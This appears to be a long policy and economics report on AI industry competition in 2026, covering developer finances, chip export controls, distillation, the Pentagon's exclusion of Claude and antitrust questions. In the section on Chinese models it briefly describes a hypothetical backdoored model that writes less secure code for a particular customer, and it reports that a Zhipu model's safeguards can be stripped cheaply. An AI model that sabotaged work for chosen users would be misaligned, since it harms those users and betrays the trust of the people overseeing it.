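| $34 billion, a fall of half | −$54 billion | −$98 billion | 2.5 years |

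Halving revenue would cost Anthropic $54 billion in the first year. The figure would be $19 billion if compute costs fell in step with sales, and the whole difference comes from fixed payments.

None of these rows is a forecast. Anthropic needs about $132 billion of revenue a year to cover the later bills. That is roughly double its third-quarter pace, and at that quarter's growth rate it would get there in under six months. Some of the commitments would also disappear. If the less certain $213.8 billion disappeared evenly over the years, the later bill would be about $87 billion, and the cash would last past 2030 even with flat revenue. The figures suggest that Anthropic could easily survive a bad year but would need its suppliers' help to survive a long stagnation.

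The suppliers would have good reason to help. Google would gain little by bankrupting a customer that has promised it $121.3 billion. It would probably accept lower payments in exchange for more shares, perhaps with voting rights this time. If the talks failed, American bankruptcy law would let Anthropic reject contracts it could not afford, and suppliers would have to claim damages alongside other creditors. In either case, a developer could survive but lose its independence, so the same number of models would be on sale but fewer companies would control them.

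### Did the railroad failures lead to consolidation?

In *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026), Tom Wheeler warns that a bust like the railroads' could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. Wheeler chaired the Federal Communications Commission, the US telephone and broadcasting regulator, from 2013 to 2017. He had earlier estimated that three companies control two-thirds of the computing power for AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Brookings Panelists* (2025).

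The best-known railroad crash began in September 1873, when Jay Cooke's bank, which was financing the Northern Pacific line, ran out of money. More than 100 railroads went bankrupt and a five-year depression followed, according to *By 1873, The Railroad Boom Had Built Some Of The Largest Fortunes* (Tiarsmith, 2026). Kshirsagar writes that the industry then consolidated until, by the early 1900s, seven financial groups controlled two-thirds of the country's track.

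That story is right about the outcome, but consolidation took much longer than it suggests. Builders more than doubled the length of American track in the 20 years after 1873, often laying new lines beside existing ones. An interview published by the journalist Derek Thompson describes further railroad-led crashes in the early 1880s and the 1890s. The large combinations that Kshirsagar names mostly date from after the panic of 1893, when courts controlled companies that owned about a quarter of the track. The banker J.P. Morgan formed the Southern Railway from bankrupt lines in 1894, and Edward Harriman's group took over the Union Pacific a few years later.

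Law also affected railroad consolidation. A railroad has high fixed costs, so competing lines often cut their rates nearly to the cost of running one more train. They tried to stop these price wars by sharing traffic or agreeing on rates, but Congress banned traffic-sharing pools in 1887, and the Supreme Court applied the Sherman Act to rate agreements in 1897. Merging was then the surest way to end a price war, until the Court broke up a combination of two northern railroads in 1904. A bust made companies cheap, but consolidation also required buyers with money and law that allowed the purchases.

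Like the railroads, frontier AI developers have high fixed costs, price cuts and heavy payment obligations. Cloud companies are likely buyers and could play the role that Morgan's bank played for the railroads. But failures are more harmful to competition in AI. A bankrupt railroad kept its tracks, and court-appointed managers kept running trains on them, sometimes at rates that solvent competitors could not match because the bankrupt line had stopped paying interest. A bankrupt developer could also keep selling its latest model, but without research that model would be out of date within months.

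Other differences favour competition. Many towns had only one railroad, and its owner kept that monopoly however many times the railroad was reorganised. AI developers sell to customers anywhere, and an open-weight model remains available after its developer fails.

### What would be left after a bust

Kshirsagar puts the useful life of railroad rolling stock and terminals at 20 to 40 years, and observes that farmers kept much of the benefit of cheap transport even after ownership had concentrated. He gives AI chips only one to three years, because newer chips overtake them and constant use wears them out. The economist Servaas Storm thinks chips and servers may become economically obsolete within two or three years. On this view, newcomers could not buy a failed developer's equipment and use it to compete, so a bust would leave more concentration and less of lasting value.

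These estimates probably understate how long a chip can do useful work. Cloud companies were still renting out Nvidia's A100 in 2025, five years after it came out. An old chip stays in use as long as its rent exceeds its running costs. Suppose a new chip does three times the work of an old one and rents for $3 an hour. The old chip can then rent for about $1, and if electricity and upkeep cost 40 cents, its owner clears 60 cents an hour. If a bust halves rents, the owner still clears 10 cents. The chip's resale price would collapse, which would badly hurt anyone who had borrowed to buy it, but someone who bought it for almost nothing could still use it to sell access to an open-weight model.

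Old chips would be much less useful to a newcomer training a frontier model, because its competitors would be using chips that did three times as much work per hour. A bust could therefore increase the number of companies hosting models at low prices while reducing the number of frontier developers.

Data-centre buildings and power connections last far longer than chips. Nandlall (2026), in *What will an AI crash look like?*, prefers a comparison with the fibre-optic networks of the late 1990s, whose first investors lost heavily. He expects that utilities and infrastructure funds will be able to buy AI's leftover assets cheaply. The fibre bust also ended in consolidation among the carriers, but most of the companies that later built businesses on cheap bandwidth, such as streaming services, were newcomers.

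### The autumn 2026 share fall

Investors were already nervous by October 2026. Dayen (2026), in *The Week AI Blinked?*, summed up their complaint that AI was an unprofitable business built on what might be a fabulous technology. On November 5 the Nasdaq Composite, an index heavy in technology shares, fell 5.5 percent to about 12 percent below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). Reuters reported that investors doubted the returns on AI spending and the financing behind it. 24/7 Wall St. reported that the main index of chip shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November.

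Two weeks after the worst day, Anthropic sold a record $81.3 billion of shares in its initial public offering. The previous record was the $75 billion that SpaceX raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The shares sold at $83 and closed the first day at $97.17 (The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026), which valued Anthropic at about $1.75 trillion. Some of the money went to existing shareholders, who were also selling.

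The fall in share prices therefore did not cut off funding, at least for the strongest independent developer, but it may have made funding more expensive. At the start of November, some investors had been considering a valuation of $1.5 trillion, down from about $2 trillion in earlier reports.

### Who could outlast a funding drought

Developers inside profitable companies look safest. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, argues that cloud companies can bear short-term losses and will gain in the long run because developers depend on them. Kshirsagar expects only Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta to have the steady cash flow to keep replacing their chips.

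That cash flow was no longer steady by late 2026. The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026) reports that spending on data centres had pushed Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, into negative free cash flow, meaning they spent more than their businesses brought in. Unlike Anthropic, they can cut that spending and rely on advertising revenue. But a parent company that survives a downturn may still close its model business. Amazon, for instance, could stop developing Ergo and keep selling Claude.

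Anthropic and SpaceXAI entered the winter with money from recent share sales. Anthropic also had a credit line, which brought its liquidity to $146.6 billion at the end of September, before its offering. OpenAI was more exposed because it was losing money, had large commitments, and had no public listing when Anthropic's shares began trading. If the market closed before OpenAI could sell shares, it would depend on private investors and on suppliers such as Microsoft.

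Smaller developers have less cash but also far smaller bills. Mistral's main training run for Large 4 used an estimated $23 million of chip time, which is about what Anthropic pays its suppliers every three hours, at $69.8 billion a year. Smaller developers could survive a downturn by selling cheaper models, but they would find it very hard to reach the frontier during one. The total number of developers might therefore stay about the same while the number at the frontier fell.

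### Taking the people and leaving the company

A failing developer can disappear without bankruptcy or an ordinary takeover if a larger company hires its staff and licenses its technology. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, which made the chatbot Pi, and paid the company about $650 million, largely to license its models. Amazon made a similar arrangement that June with Adept, which developed AI agents. In 2025 Google reportedly paid $2.4 billion to license technology from Windsurf, a maker of coding tools, and hire its leaders.

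American law encourages this form of deal. Companies must notify the government before buying shares or assets worth more than roughly $130 million, but hiring people is not a purchase, and a non-exclusive licence generally does not count as one. Antitrust agencies can still challenge such a deal, though usually after the staff have moved. Britain's competition authority did treat Microsoft's deal with Inflection as a merger in 2024, but cleared it because Inflection had been too small a competitor to matter.

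Character.AI, which let people talk to invented characters, shows what can happen to the company left behind. It had 12 million active users and, according to Dayen, exorbitant computing costs. In August 2024 Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion for a licence and hired the founders. Character.AI stopped training its own large models, which left one fewer potential developer of frontier models. It went bankrupt in October 2026, after lawsuits over the deaths of young users and years of high costs. In December it announced that a buyer had bid just over $32 million for the platform at auction.

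In a downturn, even an open takeover would be easier to defend. American merger law allows a company to buy a competitor that would otherwise fail, if the competitor cannot reorganise in bankruptcy and has tried and failed to find a buyer that would do less harm to competition. A developer with yearly compute bills of tens of billions of dollars would have few possible buyers, and the most likely would be the cloud companies it owed the money to.

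## Chip export controls, distillation and other trade restrictions

Cloud companies may determine which American developers survive a shortage of money. The US government has a similar influence over Chinese developers, because it controls who may buy the best American chips. In 2026 it also restricted Anthropic, a leading American developer. Such measures change how many companies can compete at the frontier, even when officials adopt them purely for national security.

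### How a chip shortage raises a rival's costs

A developer that cannot buy Nvidia's best chips has to use slower ones, rent computing power abroad or buy from smugglers. A 2025 discussion on the forum LessWrong, *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, estimated that Huawei's large linked systems were about half as cost-efficient as those American companies could buy.

Suppose that a follower can train a model for $1 billion on Nvidia chips and serve it for $0.10 a unit, and that the market price is $0.50. With fixed cost F, price p and serving cost c, it breaks even after selling

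F / (p − c) = 1 / (0.50 − 0.10) = 2.5 billion units

If worse chips double a rival's fixed cost and its cost per unit, it has to sell 2/(0.50 − 0.20), or about 6.7 billion units, to break even. That is 2.7 times as many as before, because it has more to recover and earns less on each unit. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. Unlike in a price war, a leader that benefits from it doesn't have to sell anything at a loss.

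Open-weight models weaken this effect. An American host can run a Chinese model on Nvidia chips, so export controls hardly change the price of using a model that is already public. The controls limit competition mainly by making the next Chinese model later or worse. They can also leave a Chinese developer with too few chips to serve foreign customers itself, which gives it a reason to publish the weights and let other companies host the model.

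### American controls up to December 2026

The United States has tightened its chip export controls since 2022, with several reversals. The table draws on the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide to the latest rule, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), and on two Reuters reports carried by AsiaOne in 2026, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* and *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*.

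| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The United States restricts sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China |
| January 2025 | The Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for chips and some model weights |
| May 2025 | The Trump administration announces that it will not enforce the rule |
| December 2025 to May 2026 | The Commerce Department approves sales of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies |
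| January 2026 | The department begins to consider applications to sell Nvidia's H200 case by case |
| November 17, 2026 | Nvidia discloses that it has stopped shipping licensed chips to China |
| November 19, 2026 | A rule on remote access to chips takes effect |

Approved sales did not always lead to deliveries. Beijing wants Chinese companies to depend less on American technology and withheld permission for large imports of the H200. In November, about 600,000 of these chips were in storage in Hong Kong, while several major Chinese internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, did not say why shipments had stopped or whether they would resume.

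The remote-access rule closes a legal route around the controls. Chinese developers had been renting Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in data centres outside China, mainly in South-East Asia. Exporters now need a licence if they know a data centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, calculated by multiplying a chip's trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 is rated at about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s or about 300 Blackwell chips, far too few to train a frontier model. Linked data centres count as one, so a developer can't avoid the limit by spreading its work over several sites. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies at this scale have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

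The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The bureau (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, normally writes such rules itself. A fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, that he had never seen this happen before.

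Congress may go further. On December 4, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that congressional leaders had agreed to attach three export-control bills to the annual defence bill, one of which would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Smuggling is harder to legislate against, and senators questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about it on December 3. *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) examines what senators still don't know about how many chips reached China.

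### What the Horinger comparison measures

Huawei, China's largest designer of AI chips, has a data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, published by Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to estimate that 286 megawatts of power is available to servers in four buildings there. They counted the cooling units on and around the buildings and calculated how much heat these could remove. Servers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so the cooling capacity indicates how much power they can use.

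Three of the buildings appeared to be running. In some images the blades of the cooling fans left coloured traces, which showed that the fans were turning. Cottier and Bye then used Huawei's estimated chip sales to work out which chips each building probably contained, allowing four months from sale to use. They estimated about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs. A 910C does about 0.76 times the work of an H100, so the site has roughly the capacity of 81,000 H100s.

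Huawei's Horinger data centre has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. The 90 percent confidence interval for Horinger runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, or between 3 and 12 percent of Colossus 2's capacity if the figure for Colossus 2 is right. Horinger will probably remain far behind, since Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects growth to only 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028.

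Horinger is one of the largest sites in China, so the comparison shows that no Chinese developer is likely to have a domestic data centre like Colossus 2. Horinger also probably has many users, so its full capacity may not be available to any one developer. The comparison is weak evidence about national totals, because a country can have many medium-sized sites.

Huawei's total chip sales give a better idea of China's shortage. By the end of March 2026, Huawei had sold an estimated 907,000 of its 910C chips, with the combined computing power of about 690,000 H100s, or roughly 60 percent of Colossus 2 alone. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) puts Huawei's total output of computing power at about 4 percent of Nvidia's.

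Nvidia's lead over Huawei in total computing power may grow. Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor quickly enough to keep it busy. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2028 and to get nine times as much computing out of each gigabyte, which implies about 100 times as much computing power in total.

But Chinese developers don't rely only on domestic chips. ServerNews, a Russian trade publication, relayed a *South China Morning Post* report that China would have remote access to the equivalent of 1 million H100s abroad in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. If that is right, Chinese companies rented more computing power abroad in 2026 than all of Huawei's 910Cs could supply, and the new remote-access rule could hurt them more than the end of H200 shipments. The total is uncertain, and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute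 Does China Have?* argues that the American government cannot know how China uses computing power unless cloud companies have to identify their customers.

### DeepSeek's use of Huawei chips

Serving a finished model on Chinese chips is easier than training one, because a small group of chips can answer a request, while training needs thousands to work together for weeks. DeepSeek announced in December that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for V4.1 Flash, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. DeepSeek also published the code it uses to run models on the chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* cites unstable and badly documented software as a main reason Chinese developers prefer Western chips, so the code could help other companies more than the chips themselves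 do.

The evidence on training is thinner. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines leaked remarks about Huawei's systems by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and a claim by the delivery company Meituan that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. If Meituan's claim is accurate, a Chinese developer can train a large model without Nvidia chips. It would not follow that such training is cheap, or that there are enough domestic chips for every developer who wants to do it. Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that Huawei shelved plans in September 2026 to sell its AI chips worldwide because it could not meet demand in China.

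### Do the controls hold Chinese developers back?

Supporters of the controls argue that China's lack of chips is America's main advantage. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, calculates that exporting three million H200s to China in 2026 would have given it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. On this view, the chips would have helped Chinese developers catch up and let them build data centres abroad.

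Opponents think the controls create the competitors they are meant to prevent. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes how Chinese developers have responded to scarcity by building models that need less computing power, using domestic chips and releasing models openly. Huang told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Nvidia has an interest in selling there, and Hugging Face, which distributes open-weight models, benefits from the trend it describes.

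Both accounts can be partly right. A shortage can force a developer to become more efficient and still leave it worse off than it would have been with more chips. Efficient methods also spread. If DeepSeek publishes a way to train a model with half the computing power, Anthropic can use it on many more chips.

A simple calculation suggests that chips alone cannot explain how close Chinese developers are to American ones. If better methods halve the computing power needed for a given result every eight months, a developer with a 14th of the leader's computing power would need about 30 months to match what the leader can do today. Yet Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. Their developers must have had more computing power than the domestic figures suggest, or learned a great deal from the leaders, or both.

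The effect of the controls is hard to measure from past data because they were already in force when ChatGPT appeared. Moonshot may provide a better test. It got the vast majority of its access to Nvidia chips through data centres outside China and used them to train Kimi K3, according to a report by The Information that Parekh (2026) summarises in *AI*. Moonshot has already abandoned a planned $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia. If the controls are effective, its next models should fall further behind than those of developers that rely on Huawei chips. If scarcity mainly produces efficiency, Moonshot should soon need less computing power for the same result, and its lag should hardly change.

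Researchers would need to know how much computing power went into each model, since a developer might keep up by renting it elsewhere. They would also have to separate the effects of the chip rule from those of a simultaneous crackdown on distillation. The dates may help, because American developers tightened their defences against distillation in September, while existing overseas data centres can serve Chinese customers until mid-February. Models that finish training before then should mainly reflect the September measures.

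### Why distillation saves a follower money

Distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, is most useful for hard tasks, where correct examples are expensive to produce. Suppose a follower wants to train its model on a million solved programming problems. Its own model solves such a problem once in 200 attempts, at $0.50 an attempt, so each solution costs $100. A stronger model solves half of them at $2 an attempt, or $4 a solution. The follower would pay $4 million for the examples instead of $100 million.

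The saving is largest for a developer short of chips, because it would otherwise have to use its own chips for those failed attempts. Export controls therefore increase the value of distillation. But the follower still has to pretrain a capable model of its own. It can copy only what the leader's public models can do, and it may copy their mistakes too.

Developers can limit distillation. Parekh reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have policed it much more aggressively since September. Chinese researchers believe that the companies' newest models leave a statistical fingerprint in their text and give weaker answers to suspicious accounts. Both companies' terms also restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing models, and this applies to American start-ups trying to catch up as well as to Chinese developers such as Moonshot.

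### The September advisory and the disagreement over its importance

On September 8, 2026, the National Security Agency, the Federal Bureau of Investigation and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. In a later report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China added that major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts and proxy networks, which hide where a request comes from.

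In talks with the United States in July, Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). Distillation is indeed common and not in itself illegal, and American developers use it to make small models from their own large ones. But defending the technique does not answer the charge of using false accounts to get around a supplier's terms.

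An unnamed American official told Reuters that the US government regards distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Parekh, citing The Information, reports that in an internal discussion in October, DeepSeek researchers thought the American lead could grow from between three and six months to nine months if distillation became impossible.

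At the middle of that range, the lead would double from 4.5 months to nine. In the hypothetical race between a leader and a follower, the gap settled at a/k. If the leader's research advantage a stays the same, a doubled gap means that the follower's rate of learning k has halved. DeepSeek's researchers would then be attributing to distillation about half of what Chinese developers learn from the leaders. Both descriptions given to Reuters are consistent with that share, so the two sides may disagree more about what to call the effect than about its size.

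### American companies that use Chinese models

On November 20, the Republican chairs of the two House committees published the results of an investigation they began in April. They examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They chose the companies as examples, and Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) found no allegation that any of them had broken the law.

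Airbnb uses versions of Alibaba's Qwen for an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Another version summarises some 250,000 support cases and calls daily, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that had each cost it at least $5,000 in computing and operations. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer, so surveys of spending miss this use.

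The committees compare the trend to the spread of Huawei's telephone equipment, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model it had built into a larger system could take six months. That is considerable lock-in, although DoorDash would face much of it with any model it had adapted so heavily.

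The chairs want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). They are not proposing a general ban on private use.

The parts of their security case do not all support such bans equally well. The committee warns that a model's behaviour can differ in ways that ordinary tests miss. For example, a model might write less secure code when it detects a particular customer. That is a good reason to keep the model out of power grids and government systems, even if nobody has shown that a current model does this. Running the model on American servers greatly reduces the risk that user data will reach China, as the committees acknowledge, but it doesn't remove flaws introduced in training.

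The committee also reports that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, can build complete exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a security flaw. An American developer judged the model comparable to Mythos Preview, which five months earlier had seemed too dangerous for general release. Removing the Zhipu model's safeguards costs a few thousand dollars in computing power. In South Korea, an attacker who broke into several banks reportedly used a Chinese tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. These dangers are serious, but barring Airbnb or a power company from using Qwen would not stop a criminal from downloading it. They are a better reason to strengthen defences, which the committee also recommends.

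The committee is also concerned about dependence on Chinese models. Some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, much as Amazon's licence does for large hosts of Ergo. Beijing has also reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its best models. Since downloaded models keep working, the risk is mainly that later versions will be expensive or unavailable.

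### Which American developers would gain

The narrow bans would help developers that sell the closest substitutes for Chinese models. Amazon has Ergo, Meta has Muse Spark Open, and OpenAI and Google sell small closed models. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a separate bill that would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. Anthropic would gain less, since it has no open-weight model and sells nothing as cheap as Luna.

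If a broad ban removed Chinese models from the American market, prices might not rise at first, because GPT-6 Luna was already cheaper than DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash in September 2026. But the next alternative to Luna might be Ergo, which costs six times as much for output at Amazon's standard price. OpenAI could then raise Luna's price substantially before customers had a cheaper alternative.

Anysphere would be in a particularly difficult position, because a cheap Chinese model lets it run some of Cursor's work without buying from competitors. Without such models, it would have to find a good enough American open model or depend more on those competitors.

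Anthropic and OpenAI would gain most from measures that slow Chinese developers. If a frontier model earns $2.5 billion a month above its serving cost until an open model matches it, it earns $10 billion with a four-month lag and $22.5 billion with a nine-month lag. Chip controls and limits on distillation could therefore be worth far more to the leaders than a ban on using Qwen in government work. Trailing American developers would also benefit from weaker Chinese competition, but limits on distillation would make it harder for them to catch up.

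None of this shows that officials acted to protect American developers. A rule can have a sound security purpose and still have the drawback of reducing competition. Bans limited to sensitive uses would leave most businesses free to choose a Chinese model, and would preserve most of the effect that Chinese models have on prices.

### The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

The US government has also used national-security law against a leading American developer. In July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon that prohibited the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to demand that its AI contracts permit "any lawful use". Anthropic refused on February 26.

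According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Hegseth determined on March 3 that Claude presented a significant supply-chain risk. Three days later the department ordered the removal of Anthropic's products as soon as practical and no later than September 2, 180 days after the order. The exclusion also bars contractors from using Claude for Pentagon work and has no published end date.

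The Pentagon relied on two separate laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts and got different results.

| | California federal court | Federal appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Date of ruling | August 2026 | September 25, 2026 |
| What Anthropic challenged | One supply-chain designation | A second designation, under a 2018 law on secure government purchasing |
| Result | Unlawful | Upheld by two votes to one |
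| Reasoning | The Pentagon was retaliating against Anthropic | The department had enough support for its finding of a security risk |

*Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the California judge found no meaningful threat to national security. The Washington court accepted a different argument, with Judge Gregory Katsas writing that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing authorised work. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the ruling lets the Pentagon continue to remove Claude. Anthropic disagreed and said it was considering further review.

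The direct loss was small. Even if the Pentagon had been due to pay the whole $200 million in the second quarter of 2026, that would have been under 2 percent of Anthropic's revenue that quarter. Revenue still more than doubled in the second quarter, and Mowshowitz attributes its slower growth in the third quarter mainly to the quality of Anthropic's models.

Contractors could increase the indirect loss. Suppose an engineering company spends $10 million a year on Claude, including $2 million for military projects. It may decide that keeping two systems is too much trouble and move everything to OpenAI. Anthropic would then lose five times as much revenue as the order requires. Nobody has published figures on how often this happened.

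The exclusion matters more for competition within military AI. Google, OpenAI and xAI had received similar contracts in 2025, so the Pentagon went from four frontier suppliers to three. The ruling also gives other developers a reason to accept whatever terms the department wants, since those that refuse may lose the business of its contractors as well as the contract.

### The export controls on Fable and Mythos

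The Commerce Department placed export controls on two of Anthropic's most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It lifted them on June 30, 2026, after a review of national-security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Customers began to regain access the next day (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). The controls lasted less than three months, since both models came after Mythos Preview, which dates from April.

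The controls did not stop Anthropic's growth that quarter, but they may still have cost it money. If rivals take four months to match a new model, its developer loses a quarter of the time in which it can charge a premium for each month the model is off the market. OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 Sol four days before the controls ended, and businesses that were waiting for Fable could soon try Sol instead.

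The November remote-access rule removed the export category for model weights that the AI Diffusion Rule had created. A future administration that wanted to control a model's weights would need another legal basis or a new rule. The June episode suggests that it could find one quickly, and the most likely target would be a developer whose best model is well ahead of the others.

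## Lobbying: the request for an antitrust exemption and the White House accord

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading developers to slow down together. American antitrust law may forbid that, because the companies would no longer be competing on how fast they improve their products, which matters to customers. An antitrust exemption could therefore weaken competition without reducing the number of competitors. On September 29, the Trump administration signed a voluntary safety accord with Anthropic and five other companies, although it had restricted Anthropic twice that year.

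### Who asked for what

According to Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*, Amodei thought in January that slowing AI down was essentially impossible because authoritarian countries would carry on regardless. By September 12 he had changed his mind. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps. First, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. Anthropic committed to this at once. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He described some forms of the second step as "legally challenging" and in need of government support.

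According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, Amodei's essay asked for a narrow waiver to cover certain safety conversations. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached both Congress and federal regulators about a much broader exemption, which would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown. The waiver might let Anthropic and OpenAI compare safety test results, while the broader exemption could also let them agree when to release their models. If both accounts are right, some companies asked for more in private than Amodei did in public.

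Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman supported the essay on the day it appeared. Two days later Altman said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or a new law. The next day his policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

On September 15 the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that companies seeking both regulation and an antitrust exemption wanted "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge" (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Another senior American official was more open to the idea, saying that enforcers needed to hear more about safety collaborations before judging them (Law360, *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*).

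### The accord of September 29

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, the parent of SpaceXAI, signed the accord with President Trump. It covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (webindia123, 2026) describes four layers of controls and audits, which Congress could later write into law.

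The accord took up Amodei's idea of outside checks but not his slowdown. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

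On December 3 the White House added deadlines, according to Reuters. The six companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

### Why antitrust law makes rivals hesitate

Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as price-fixing, as illegal in themselves. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs the harms and benefits to competition. A joint project to find security flaws would normally fall under the rule of reason, but a promise by rivals not to release better models before spring looks more like an agreement to limit output, which courts often condemn without a full inquiry.

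Safety is a weak defence in antitrust cases. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on price competition among members by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition itself was harmful, since Congress had already decided in favour of it. The same reasoning applies to Amodei's argument that commercial rivalry leads to a "race to the bottom".

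Companies have also used cooperation to delay safer products. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the main American carmakers for agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls. The carmakers had presented the arrangement as joint research, and they settled without admitting guilt.

Official encouragement does not necessarily protect an agreement. In *Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known of and approved their scheme to support petrol prices. The Supreme Court replied that only the procedure Congress had laid down could give them immunity. By the same reasoning, signing an accord at the White House would not legalise a later pact on release dates. Asking for an exemption is lawful, however, because the Court protects joint efforts to persuade the government.

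Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in California on September 18, in *Buist v. Anthropic*. They allege that the four companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, which may have harmed paying subscribers, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' public replies as acceptance, and they cite his remark about a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk. The complaint contains no leaked documents and, Stan notes, does not claim that the companies' safety concerns are false.

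The consumers will have to prove that the companies made an agreement, since companies may lawfully make similar choices independently. They also need evidence of a slowdown. OpenAI and Anthropic both released new, cheaper models four days after the complaint, so a slowdown was at least hard to see from outside the companies.

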